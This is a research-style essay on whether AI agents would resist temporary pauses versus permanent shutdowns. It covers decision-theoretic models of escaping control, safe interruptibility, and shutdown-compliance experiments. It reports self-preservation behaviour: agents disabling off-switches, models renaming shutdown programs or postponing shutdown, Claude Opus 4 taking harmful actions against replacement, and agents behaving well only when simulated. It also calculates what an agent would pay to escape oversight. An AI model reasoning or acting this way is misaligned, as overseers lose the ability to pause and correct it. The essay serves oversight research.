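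Overseers could try to create such a situation as a test, but an agent that suspected a test would no longer think resistance was safe. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that, in general, if a system can behave differently when it detects signs of a test, no finite set of behavioral tests can distinguish an aligned system from one that complies only under testing. The tests can still reveal bad behavior and show how a system acts in the conditions tested. *Norms at a Price* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers should interpret gains in compliance as better test-taking until they can rule out that systems recognize tests.

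An agent with a bad goal may also accept a pause because it expects a better chance to resist later. But waiting is risky if its developers might change its goal in the meantime. If the agent is almost sure that they will use the pause to change its goal, ε is close to 1, and it has little to lose by resisting. Accepting such a pause is stronger evidence about the agent than accepting one that leaves its goal alone, if the agent believed it could resist.

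Even then, the evidence is mostly about whether the agent accepts correction. An agent whose only goal was to cure a disease would also have a reason to resist a change of goal, even though the goal is good. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that accepting correction and producing good outcomes are logically independent. An agent can allow its overseers to shut it down and still do more harm than good on average, for example if they fail to notice when they should intervene, while another may do good on average even though it prevents them from shutting it down.

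When an agent with bad goals accepts a pause, overseers still gain time to examine it. Santos-Grueiro argues that telling such agents apart requires information beyond their behavior, such as evidence about their internal workings. Overseers can look for that evidence during the pause, whatever the agent's reason for accepting it.

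## One pause compared with a lasting power to pause

Overseers who can pause an agent once can usually do it again. A very patient agent that would lose 10 points in one ten-step pause might lose hundreds over many such pauses, and it could avoid them all by escaping its overseers' control. So an agent that wouldn't resist a one-time pause may still have good reason to resist its overseers' lasting power to pause it.

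### A model of escaping control for good

Denis Saklakov models this choice for permanent shutdowns in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An agent earns one point per step. While it stays under human control, people shut it down for good with probability p at each step. The agent can instead escape at the first step. It then earns nothing on that step and loses another C points, but afterwards it earns a point at every step with no risk of shutdown.

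Under human control, the risk of shutdown acts as extra discounting. Each step multiplies a future point's value by γ(1−p) instead of γ, and the agent's whole future is worth 1/(1−γ(1−p)). Escaping is worth γ/(1−γ) − C. The agent does better to escape if C is below the threshold

C* = γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p)).

At γ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, a future free of human control is worth 99 points and a supervised one 50.25, so the agent would give up to 48.75 points to escape. A less patient agent with γ = 0.9 would give up at most 3.74 points, even if the risk of shutdown were 10 percent per step. At γ = 0.5, the agent would not escape even if the risk were 50 percent and C were zero, because escaping would still lose it the point it could have earned on the first step.

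The model's most important simplification is that escape always succeeds. It also assumes that the risk p is fixed, so the agent can't gain its overseers' trust by cooperating, and that the agent earns as much alone as with their help. All three assumptions make escape look more attractive than it would usually be. Saklakov also considers only two options, escaping at once and never escaping. That is reasonable when the chance of success and the loss C never change, but an agent that was becoming more capable might do better to wait.

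### The same model with pauses

Suppose that each shutdown is instead a pause of k steps, after which the agent is certain to resume (own calculation). The agent then has the same future ahead of it after every pause. If W is the value of that future under human control, then

W = 1 + γ(1−p)W + pγ^(k+1)W.

The first term is the point the agent earns now. The second term covers the case where it keeps working, and the third covers the case where a pause puts its next working step k+1 steps away. Solving for W gives W = 1/(1−γ(1−p)−pγ^(k+1)). For ten-step pauses with γ = 0.99 and p = 1 percent, W is about 91.4, so the threshold C* falls from 48.75 to about 7.6.

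The table shows the most an agent would give up to escape, alongside what it would give up to avoid one ten-step pause starting immediately.

| Discount factor γ | To escape a 1% risk of shutdown per step | To escape a 1% risk of a ten-step pause per step | To avoid one ten-step pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 48.7 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.999 | 908 | 89 | 10.0 |
| 0.9999 | 9,900 | 908 | 10.0 |

In the first row, the agent would give up less to end all future pauses than to avoid one that is about to start. Its effective horizon is 100 steps, and the first of those future pauses is about 100 steps away on average, so the agent discounts it heavily. The most patient agent in the table would give up about 90 times as much to end all future pauses as to avoid a single pause that is about to start.

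Replacing shutdowns with pauses can still change what an agent does. If escaping meant giving up 20 points, the agent with γ = 0.99 would escape from overseers who might shut it down but not from overseers who might pause it. Saklakov argues that if an agent stands to gain by escaping, overseers who realize this will shut it down first, so the two sides can coexist only if the agent would lose by escaping. By that reasoning, this agent and its overseers could coexist if the overseers used pauses instead of shutdowns. At γ = 0.999, the agent would escape in either case despite losing 20 points.

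### Why patience doesn't help with recurring pauses

If the agent has a 1 percent chance of being paused after each working step, and each pause lasts ten steps, it works for an average of 100 steps between pauses. It is therefore paused for about 10 of every 110 steps, or 9 percent of the time. In general, if the chance of a pause after each working step is p and each pause lasts k steps, the share of time paused is pk/(1+pk).

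A very patient agent loses a nearly fixed number of points to a single pause. Recurring pauses remove a nearly fixed share of its total, so the loss grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Unlike a single pause, they also lower the agent's long-run average reward, here from 1 point per step to about 0.91. An agent that cares only about that average would therefore give up any finite number of points to end them.

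The risk of not resuming also adds up over repeated pauses. If each pause has a 1 percent chance of becoming a termination, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of resuming after all of its first 100 pauses. At γ = 0.9999, the most the agent would give up to escape the power to pause rises from 908 points to about 5,200 because of this risk (own calculation). A small risk that might be tolerable for one pause can therefore make a lasting power to pause much more like a power to terminate.

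### What would make the power to pause cheap

Making pauses less frequent reduces the loss, but not enough if they continue at a constant rate. With a 0.1 percent chance of a pause per step, the agent spends only 1 percent of its time paused, but over a long enough future it still loses more than any fixed number of points.

The pauses would have to keep getting rarer. Suppose the overseers first pause the agent after 100 working steps, then after another 200, then another 400, doubling the interval each time, perhaps because they have come to trust it. At the start, the agent would then give up at most about 23 points to escape the pauses at γ = 0.999 and 53 at γ = 0.9999 (own calculation), compared with 89 and 908 when pauses come at a constant rate. The amount still has no upper limit as γ approaches 1, but it grows very slowly.

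A cap on total paused time does limit the agent's loss. If the overseers can never pause the agent for more than 50 steps in total, it can't lose more than 50 points to pauses, however patient it is. But the overseers may use up their allowance. In a later emergency they would have to terminate the agent or let it continue, and an agent that foresaw this would have to count the risk of termination too.

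The overseers could also make escape risky. Suppose a failed escape leads to termination and the agent gives up nothing else by trying (C = 0). To end the recurring ten-step pauses, the agent would accept up to a 7.7 percent chance of failure at γ = 0.99 and 9.0 percent at γ = 0.999. Even a more patient agent would never accept more than about 9.1 percent, the share of its time it spends paused (own calculation).

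This is much less reassuring than the comply-or-resist rule for a single pause, under which an agent with γ = 0.9999 would accept only a 0.1 percent chance of termination. But it is far better than the result for shutdowns, where the same agent would try to escape even with a 98 percent chance of failure. A 10 percent chance of failure would deter any agent facing these pauses, provided it was sure to resume after each one. If it saw a 1 percent chance of not resuming after each pause, the agent with γ = 0.9999 would accept up to a 52 percent chance of failure.

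### When each pause is free but pausing forever is not

An agent with a completion goal, no deadline and no discounting loses nothing from any single pause, because it can still finish the task later for the same reward. But if the pauses never stop, it never finishes and gets no reward.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a similar puzzle about waiting from a 1983 article by the philosopher John Pollock. A bottle of "EverBetter Wine" keeps improving forever, and Pollock asks when we should drink it. We would always do better to wait another day, like Hutter's immortal agent, which never collects its growing reward.

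Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version with a worse outcome. A man in Purgatory can earn two days in Heaven by first spending a day in Hell. Each evening, as the man is leaving Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. Each deal is a good one, so he accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell.

One response is that his pattern of decisions is irrational even though each decision is rational. Arntzenius and colleagues reject this because people make decisions one at a time, so a rule about the whole pattern would give him no motive to refuse any particular deal. They argue that the ability to bind himself in advance can save him. For example, he could commit to exactly 1,000 deals and then collect his 2,000 days in Heaven.

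The man still has trouble choosing a number, because 1,001 deals would be better than 1,000. A paused agent does not have this trouble, because it gains nothing by waiting. It gets the full reward whether it plans to accept five pauses or 500 before insisting on working, and it gets nothing only if it plans to accept every pause forever. If an agent compares whole plans and expects the pauses never to stop, it has a reason to resist at some point, even though no particular pause gives it one. Overseers can remove that reason by committing to a last pause.

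Overseers may also put off the restart indefinitely without meaning to. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes an endless series of agents who can each press a button. An agent succeeds if it or any later agent presses the button, so each one leaves it alone if it can prove that a later one will press it. If they all reason this way, none of them ever presses it. Similarly, each shift of overseers could leave restarting a paused agent to the next shift.

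A commenter on that post doubts that the paradox matters much, because infinite situations seem unlikely. That doubt is reasonable for endless pauses, but finite versions of the problem are common. An agent with ten days of slack loses nothing by accepting five two-day pauses, but a sixth makes it miss its deadline.

The change is more gradual when the agent doesn't know how long its work will take. The agent with 40 days left might have a task that takes 20 days on average, give or take 5. If its overseers pause it for three days at a time before it starts, the first pause lowers its chance of success by 0.03 percentage points and the fifth lowers it by about 10 (own calculation). Overseers who had seen it accept the first four pauses could easily misjudge its response to the fifth.

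### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

If an agent ignored interruptions when judging its prospects, it would have no reason to avoid even an endless series of them, and some learning methods produce such agents. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot whose learning is affected by interruptions. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Carrying boxes therefore earns it only 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor job.

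Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions rather than an event in its environment. Whether the agent learns to avoid the override then depends on how it updates its estimates of each action's value.

In Q-learning, a common method, the agent values an action by adding the reward it receives to the estimated value of the best action available next, even if an overseer then makes it do something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including one an overseer forces on it.

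Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor where moving on is worth 40 points and standing still is worth 10. Overseers make it stand still half the time. Leaving aside discounting and the reward for the step itself, Q-learning assigns a value of 40 to entering the corridor, and Sarsa assigns 25. If a detour that avoids the overseers is worth 30, the robot trained with Sarsa will take it and the one trained with Q-learning won't (own calculation).

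Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. When somebody overrides the agent, it updates its estimates with an action it would have chosen itself. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions could prevent. The override must therefore sometimes fail to take effect early in training and become fully reliable only over time. Orseau and Armstrong also show how to make an idealized agent safely interruptible even though it can learn to act well in any predictable environment that a computer could simulate.

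Leike and colleagues explain that the result for Q-learning applies when overseers interrupt the agent by overriding its actions. If a freeze instead holds the robot in place whatever action it chooses, as in their test world, the freeze is part of the robot's environment, and the robot can learn to disable it.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained agents on a version of that test world in which the freeze did override their actions, and reported the results in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Agents trained with Q-learning or a modified form of Sarsa did not disable the off-switch. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa disabled it, as did those trained with an evolutionary method that searches for the behavior that earns the most reward.

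The results reversed in a second world, where a robot could drink whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky gave a small immediate reward but made many of the robot's later moves random. The two types of agent that had left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it. An agent that ignores changes to its actions will also ignore harmful changes, unless its designers represent the harm as part of its environment.

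In a third test, a supervisor ran a simulation of each agent to check whether it would exploit a flaw in its reward, and stopped it from acting in reality if it did. The agents trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept catching them. The evolutionary method produced agents that behaved well in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning result arguably preferable, even though those agents earned less, because it made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

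Safe interruptibility can also fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, so Adam stops braking. Nobody overrides Bob's car, so having each car ignore only its own interruptions when it learns doesn't solve the problem. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents can avoid the problem if they can detect one another's interruptions and exclude those moments from their learning.

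These methods all work by keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns. An agent that knew its overseers could pause it and took this into account when planning would be in the same position as the agent in Saklakov's model. It could work out what it stood to lose even if nobody had ever paused it.

Ignoring interruptions is also the wrong response to a pause that the agent should prepare for. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case of an agent whose operators interrupt it for an hour every night at 2 a.m. Ideally, the agent would accept the pause and plan its work to limit the harm, for example by not starting a delicate job at 1:55. They suggest that this may require a completely different solution, because the agent has to take the pause into account without trying to prevent it.

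## Pauses and language-model agents: evidence and practice

An agent can plan around an expected 2 a.m. pause only if it knows how much time it has and how much it loses by waiting. The models discussed so far specify both quantities. A language-model agent, such as an assistant that fixes bugs in a company's software, has no discount factor that anyone can look up, so researchers have to use its training and behavior to infer how much it discounts the future.

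### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring text more likely. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and often gets a single reward at the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for this kind of training set the discount factor γ to 1. A correct answer then earns the same reward whether it takes a hundred tokens or ten thousand.

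Older work on games and simulated robots usually discounts future rewards. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) gives γ = 0.99 as the standard discount factor for PPO, a common training method, on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The same factor would work badly if it applied to every token, because a reward 1,000 tokens away would keep less than 0.01% of its value (own calculation).

Some developers penalize long reasoning. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the reward for an answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. At γ = 0.9999, a correct answer that took 5,000 reasoning tokens earns about 61 percent of the full reward (own calculation).

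*GEM* (2025) applied a per-turn discount in a game where a small model guessed a hidden number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. With smaller discount factors, the model learned to finish in fewer turns, close to the five or six it needs if it halves the range each time. Other developers get similar efficiency by tuning the maximum number of turns.

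These discounts and limits count tokens or turns, so pausing an agent overnight between two tokens would not change its reward. The pause would matter only if it made the agent do more work afterwards. At γ = 0.9999, spending 500 extra tokens to work out where it had left off would reduce the reward by about 5 percent (own calculation). But a deadline in the prompt, such as "finish by 5 p.m.", usually refers to calendar time, so an overnight pause can make the agent miss it.

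### Why a training setting need not become a preference

Developers use the discount factor γ to calculate how to adjust a model, but they don't give it to the model as input. The model in the guessing game may have learned only a better way to search, not a general dislike of delay. Training with γ = 1 doesn't make a model endlessly patient either. If nothing in training depends on waiting, training doesn't favor any particular attitude to it.

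Training can also change a model in ways its developers did not intend. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, training examples about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. An automated search then found 6,575 datasets with unexpected effects, such as making the models trained on them resist shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read samples of the data predicted the effect correctly in 63 percent of trials, while guessing would have been right in 50 percent. These datasets contained example answers instead of rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about discount factors. Still, they are a good reason not to infer a model's patience from its training settings.

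A model may also pick up time preferences from the human writing it was trained on. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation about choosing between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum of 13 to 20 cents sooner. When the user asked how it had decided, the model replied that it had no preference of its own and had estimated how impatient people usually are. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable, but if this one is right, such a questionnaire measures the model's estimate of people's impatience.

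### Measuring patience with money

*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000 for a one-year delay, the model values money a year away at half its face value.

Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size while the exponential fit got worse. *Utility Engineering* concludes that the larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape alone doesn't show this, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep. With κ = 1 per month, a hyperbolic agent would value money a year away at a thirteenth of its face value. The main analysis also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

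In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) measured how steeply models discount delayed rewards, using a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones. The models' discount rates (κ) were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If these rates are daily, as is usual for this questionnaire, a 30-day delay would reduce a sum's value by at most 13 percent for the models and by about 28 percent for people (own calculation).

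The result was unstable, however. Reasoning before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. A consistent chooser should become more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows or the delay shrinks, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not.

Taken at face value, a κ of 0.005 per day implies that short pauses would reduce the value of a reward only slightly. A one-day pause would reduce the value of a reward due tomorrow by about 0.5 percent (own calculation). But these experiments used hypothetical money and did not interrupt any work, so they are weak evidence about how an agent would respond to being paused halfway through a task.

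Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can take a deadline into account. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts stated a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. In those cases Qwen3-4B, a small model they studied in detail, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Only leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, answered correctly at least 95 percent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

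A model that makes this mistake can't work out its slack, so the theory doesn't reliably predict how it would respond to a pause. The best models mostly avoid the mistake, at least in a problem this simple.

Developers may eventually be able to set a model's patience directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which raised the relative odds that it would favor a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. Stronger versions of the pattern made the model's writing worse.

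### Tests of how models respond to a stop

A direct test of the theory would give an agent the same task and the same request to stop, and vary only one factor, either whether the stop was temporary or how close the deadline was. As of late 2026, no such test seems to have been published.

The closest study is *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026). They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and noted how a model responded. The recordings came from a bug-fixing benchmark, a command-line benchmark, and real developers' conversations with coding assistants. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. The researchers tested seven models on six requests, each inserted at ten positions in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

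Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of the bug-fixing tests, 3.6 percent of the command-line tests and 1.4 percent of the developer conversations. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the command-line tests. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent.

None of the six requests promised that the work would resume. One told the agent that an urgent incident was "preempting" its task, a word engineers often use for jobs they restart later, but it also ordered the agent to terminate. In another, the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. Non-compliance was lowest for this request in all three settings. That fits the idea that an agent has less reason to keep working when finishing achieves nothing, although the requests also differed in other ways.

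Biyani and colleagues varied how far into a task the request arrived. A discounting agent with a completion goal loses more from a pause when it is close to finishing. In the bug-fixing tests, non-compliance rose from 0.3 percent near the start to 1.2 percent near the end, and more responses mentioned that the work was nearly done. But the theory predicts the same rise for a termination, so this result can't distinguish pauses from terminations. On command-line jobs, non-compliance instead peaked in the middle and fell towards the end, partly because fewer responses questioned whether the request was genuine. In the developer conversations, it hardly changed.

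Some responses resemble those of an agent running out of time. When the model Kimi K3 was told that it had used 95 percent of its token budget and must stop, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". A guarantee that its work would be saved might have been enough to make it comply, but nobody tested that.

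### Scores that combine pauses with permanent stops

Other 2026 test suites can't settle the question because they combine different events in a single score. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) measured self-preservation across 36 scenarios covering shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation. Another model rated each conversation from 1 to 10, and they averaged the ratings. In one conversation, a model they had trained to value its own operation was working on a university help desk during an account migration. It repeatedly recommended that the university keep it available throughout the migration, and it scored 8.

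A migration or a lockout may be temporary, while a replacement usually isn't. If half the scenarios involved pauses and half involved permanent stops, an average score of 5 could mean that a model scored 5 in every scenario, or 2 for pauses and 8 for permanent stops. Testing the theory would require distinguishing between these two cases.

The scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) has a similar problem. It reserves the lowest scores for models that readily accept "shutdown, modification, retraining, or replacement", so a model that would accept any pause but objected to retraining would not qualify. *Utility Engineering* found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which is some reason to expect models to treat retraining and pauses differently, though it did not test their views on pauses.

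### What happened when instructions were clear

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test by Palisade Research, an organization that studies AI risks. A model fetches maths problems by running a command and has to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it learns that running the command again will shut it down. If it allows the shutdown, it can't submit its answers.

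The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a trial as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command.

| Instructions | When the shutdown came | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | Before the answers were submitted | 7% |
| Warning that the model must allow a shutdown | Before the answers were submitted | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | Before the answers were submitted | 100% |
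| Same priority, and the model will be wiped and replaced | Before the answers were submitted | 100% |
| Original instructions | After the answers were submitted | 100% |

Many of the non-compliant runs were fairly mild. The model often tried to submit its answers early, save its results or read the shutdown program. With the warning in place, it sometimes tried to disable or rename that program. When given the clearer instructions, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in every run, whether or not they expected to be replaced.

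In this experiment, Google DeepMind added news of a replacement to instructions that had already produced full compliance, to see whether a greater threat would undo it. Thorstad's summary could suggest that the news made the models comply, but the experiment doesn't show that a good successor makes a model more willing to stop.

The test shows that clear instructions can outweigh an unfinished task. An agent whose only goal was to submit its answers would have resisted however clear the instructions were, so that description does not fit these systems well. The full compliance after submission fits the theory better, since the shutdown no longer threatened the task. However, a model that failed to comply in 0.1 percent of runs would still have about a 37 percent chance of complying in all 1,000 (own calculation). Google DeepMind also warns that resistance might return in a modified version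 of the test.

The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. The results also fit the explanation of a commenter on the post, who disagreed and argued that a model may recognize that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but give more weight to explicit instructions.

A test with temporary pauses could help separate the two explanations. If models resist because stopping would prevent them from finishing, a believable promise that they will resume should reduce resistance, even when the instructions are ambiguous. If the only issue is which instruction takes priority, the promise should make little difference.

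ShutdownMod could be adapted to test this. Half the requests could state that the agent will resume at 9 a.m. with its files intact, and the other half could state that nobody will resume the work. Researchers could run both versions with a deadline that evening, and again with a deadline a month away. The theory predicts the most resistance when the stop is permanent or the pause uses up the slack, and very little when the pause leaves plenty of slack.

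Such a test would need many runs because models rarely resist. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the resistance rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs for each version (own calculation). They would also have to avoid instructions so clear that models always comply, because then no difference could appear.

### Making a pause cheap in practice

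Overseers can do a good deal to limit how much a pause sets an agent back, even without knowing how patient the agent is. The most basic step is to save its work. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, normally stay fixed during a task. Its progress is in the conversation and any files it has changed, so if overseers save both, the agent can continue from the same point. This would also address the concern Kimi gave as its reason for postponing its shutdown.

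Even if an agent's files are saved during a pause, its logins can expire and colleagues may edit the code it was working on. Suppose an agent has ten hours of slack and overseers pause it for eight. If it then needs three hours to redo work, it will finish an hour late. Extending the deadline by eight hours would prevent this.

If overseers tell an agent "You will resume at 9 a.m. tomorrow" rather than "stop until further notice," it can check whether the pause fits within its slack. The overseers then have to resume the agent on time, or it will have less reason to believe the next resumption time they give.

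The agent also needs to know that the message is genuine. In the tests without signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and data that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 planted requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B obeyed none but often ignored genuine ones. With signatures and instructions for checking them, Qwen failed to comply with 11.7 percent of genuine requests on command-line jobs, compared with 47.5 percent without. Even when a signature identifies the sender, the agent can't tell from it whether the sender will keep a promise to resume.

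Overseers can often intervene without stopping the agent completely. They might first slow it down or redirect it, then pause it, then cut off its access to sensitive systems, and end its work only if the problem is severe. A patient agent that earns one point per step loses about five points if it works at half speed for ten steps, compared with ten if it is fully paused.

Graduated intervention has a drawback if pauses often lead to harsher interventions. If one pause in five ends in termination, an agent told to pause should expect about a 20 percent chance of not being resumed. Overseers who want agents to treat pauses as temporary therefore need to resume most of the agents they pause.

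These options have to exist before anyone needs them. Perez analyzed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible in principle but did not happen, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to carry it out. Perez also points out that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere. If one agent in a team pauses while the others continue, its saved work can become out of date.

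### Keeping the weights of retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, even after retiring them, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

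In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values. When the scenario left it no other option, it sometimes took harmful actions.

Anthropic's documentation page *Model deprecations* repeats the commitment to long-term preservation and says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again, but gives no date. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

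A retired model could run again if its weights are preserved, but until then it can't do any work. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one to which requests fail. An agent halfway through fixing a bug would have to stop, and the promise to preserve weights does not cover its conversation or files. Even if someone restarted the model years later, the bug would probably no longer matter. For that task, retirement is a termination unless another system takes over, so a good handover to a successor would protect the task better than storing the weights.

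The promise matters more to an agent whose goal depends on its own continued operation. Suppose such an agent discounts by γ = 0.9999 per day and gives itself a 10 percent chance of being restarted in ten years. It can then expect to keep about 7 percent of the value of its future, instead of nothing (own calculation). Retirement still takes away the other 93 percent, so the agent would have nearly as much reason to resist as without the promise.

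Even this small effect depends on the agent knowing about the promise and believing it. A model trained before November 2025 could learn of it only from a prompt or later training. Models also have some reason to doubt it, because testers often put them in fictional situations. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in a third of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions and in 89 percent of those with the advance warning. A model that suspects a shutdown notice is a trick could also suspect a promise to resume.

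*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) reports that many older Claude models expressed a strong aversion to their own retirement, and that newer ones expressed much less. The data come from Anima Labs, a research group that objects to how companies retire models. Fiora Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic has also said that its approach includes training models to view such changes more positively, so the decline does not show that the models believe the promise. Researchers could test whether the promise reduces aversion by telling the same model about it in only half of otherwise identical conversations.
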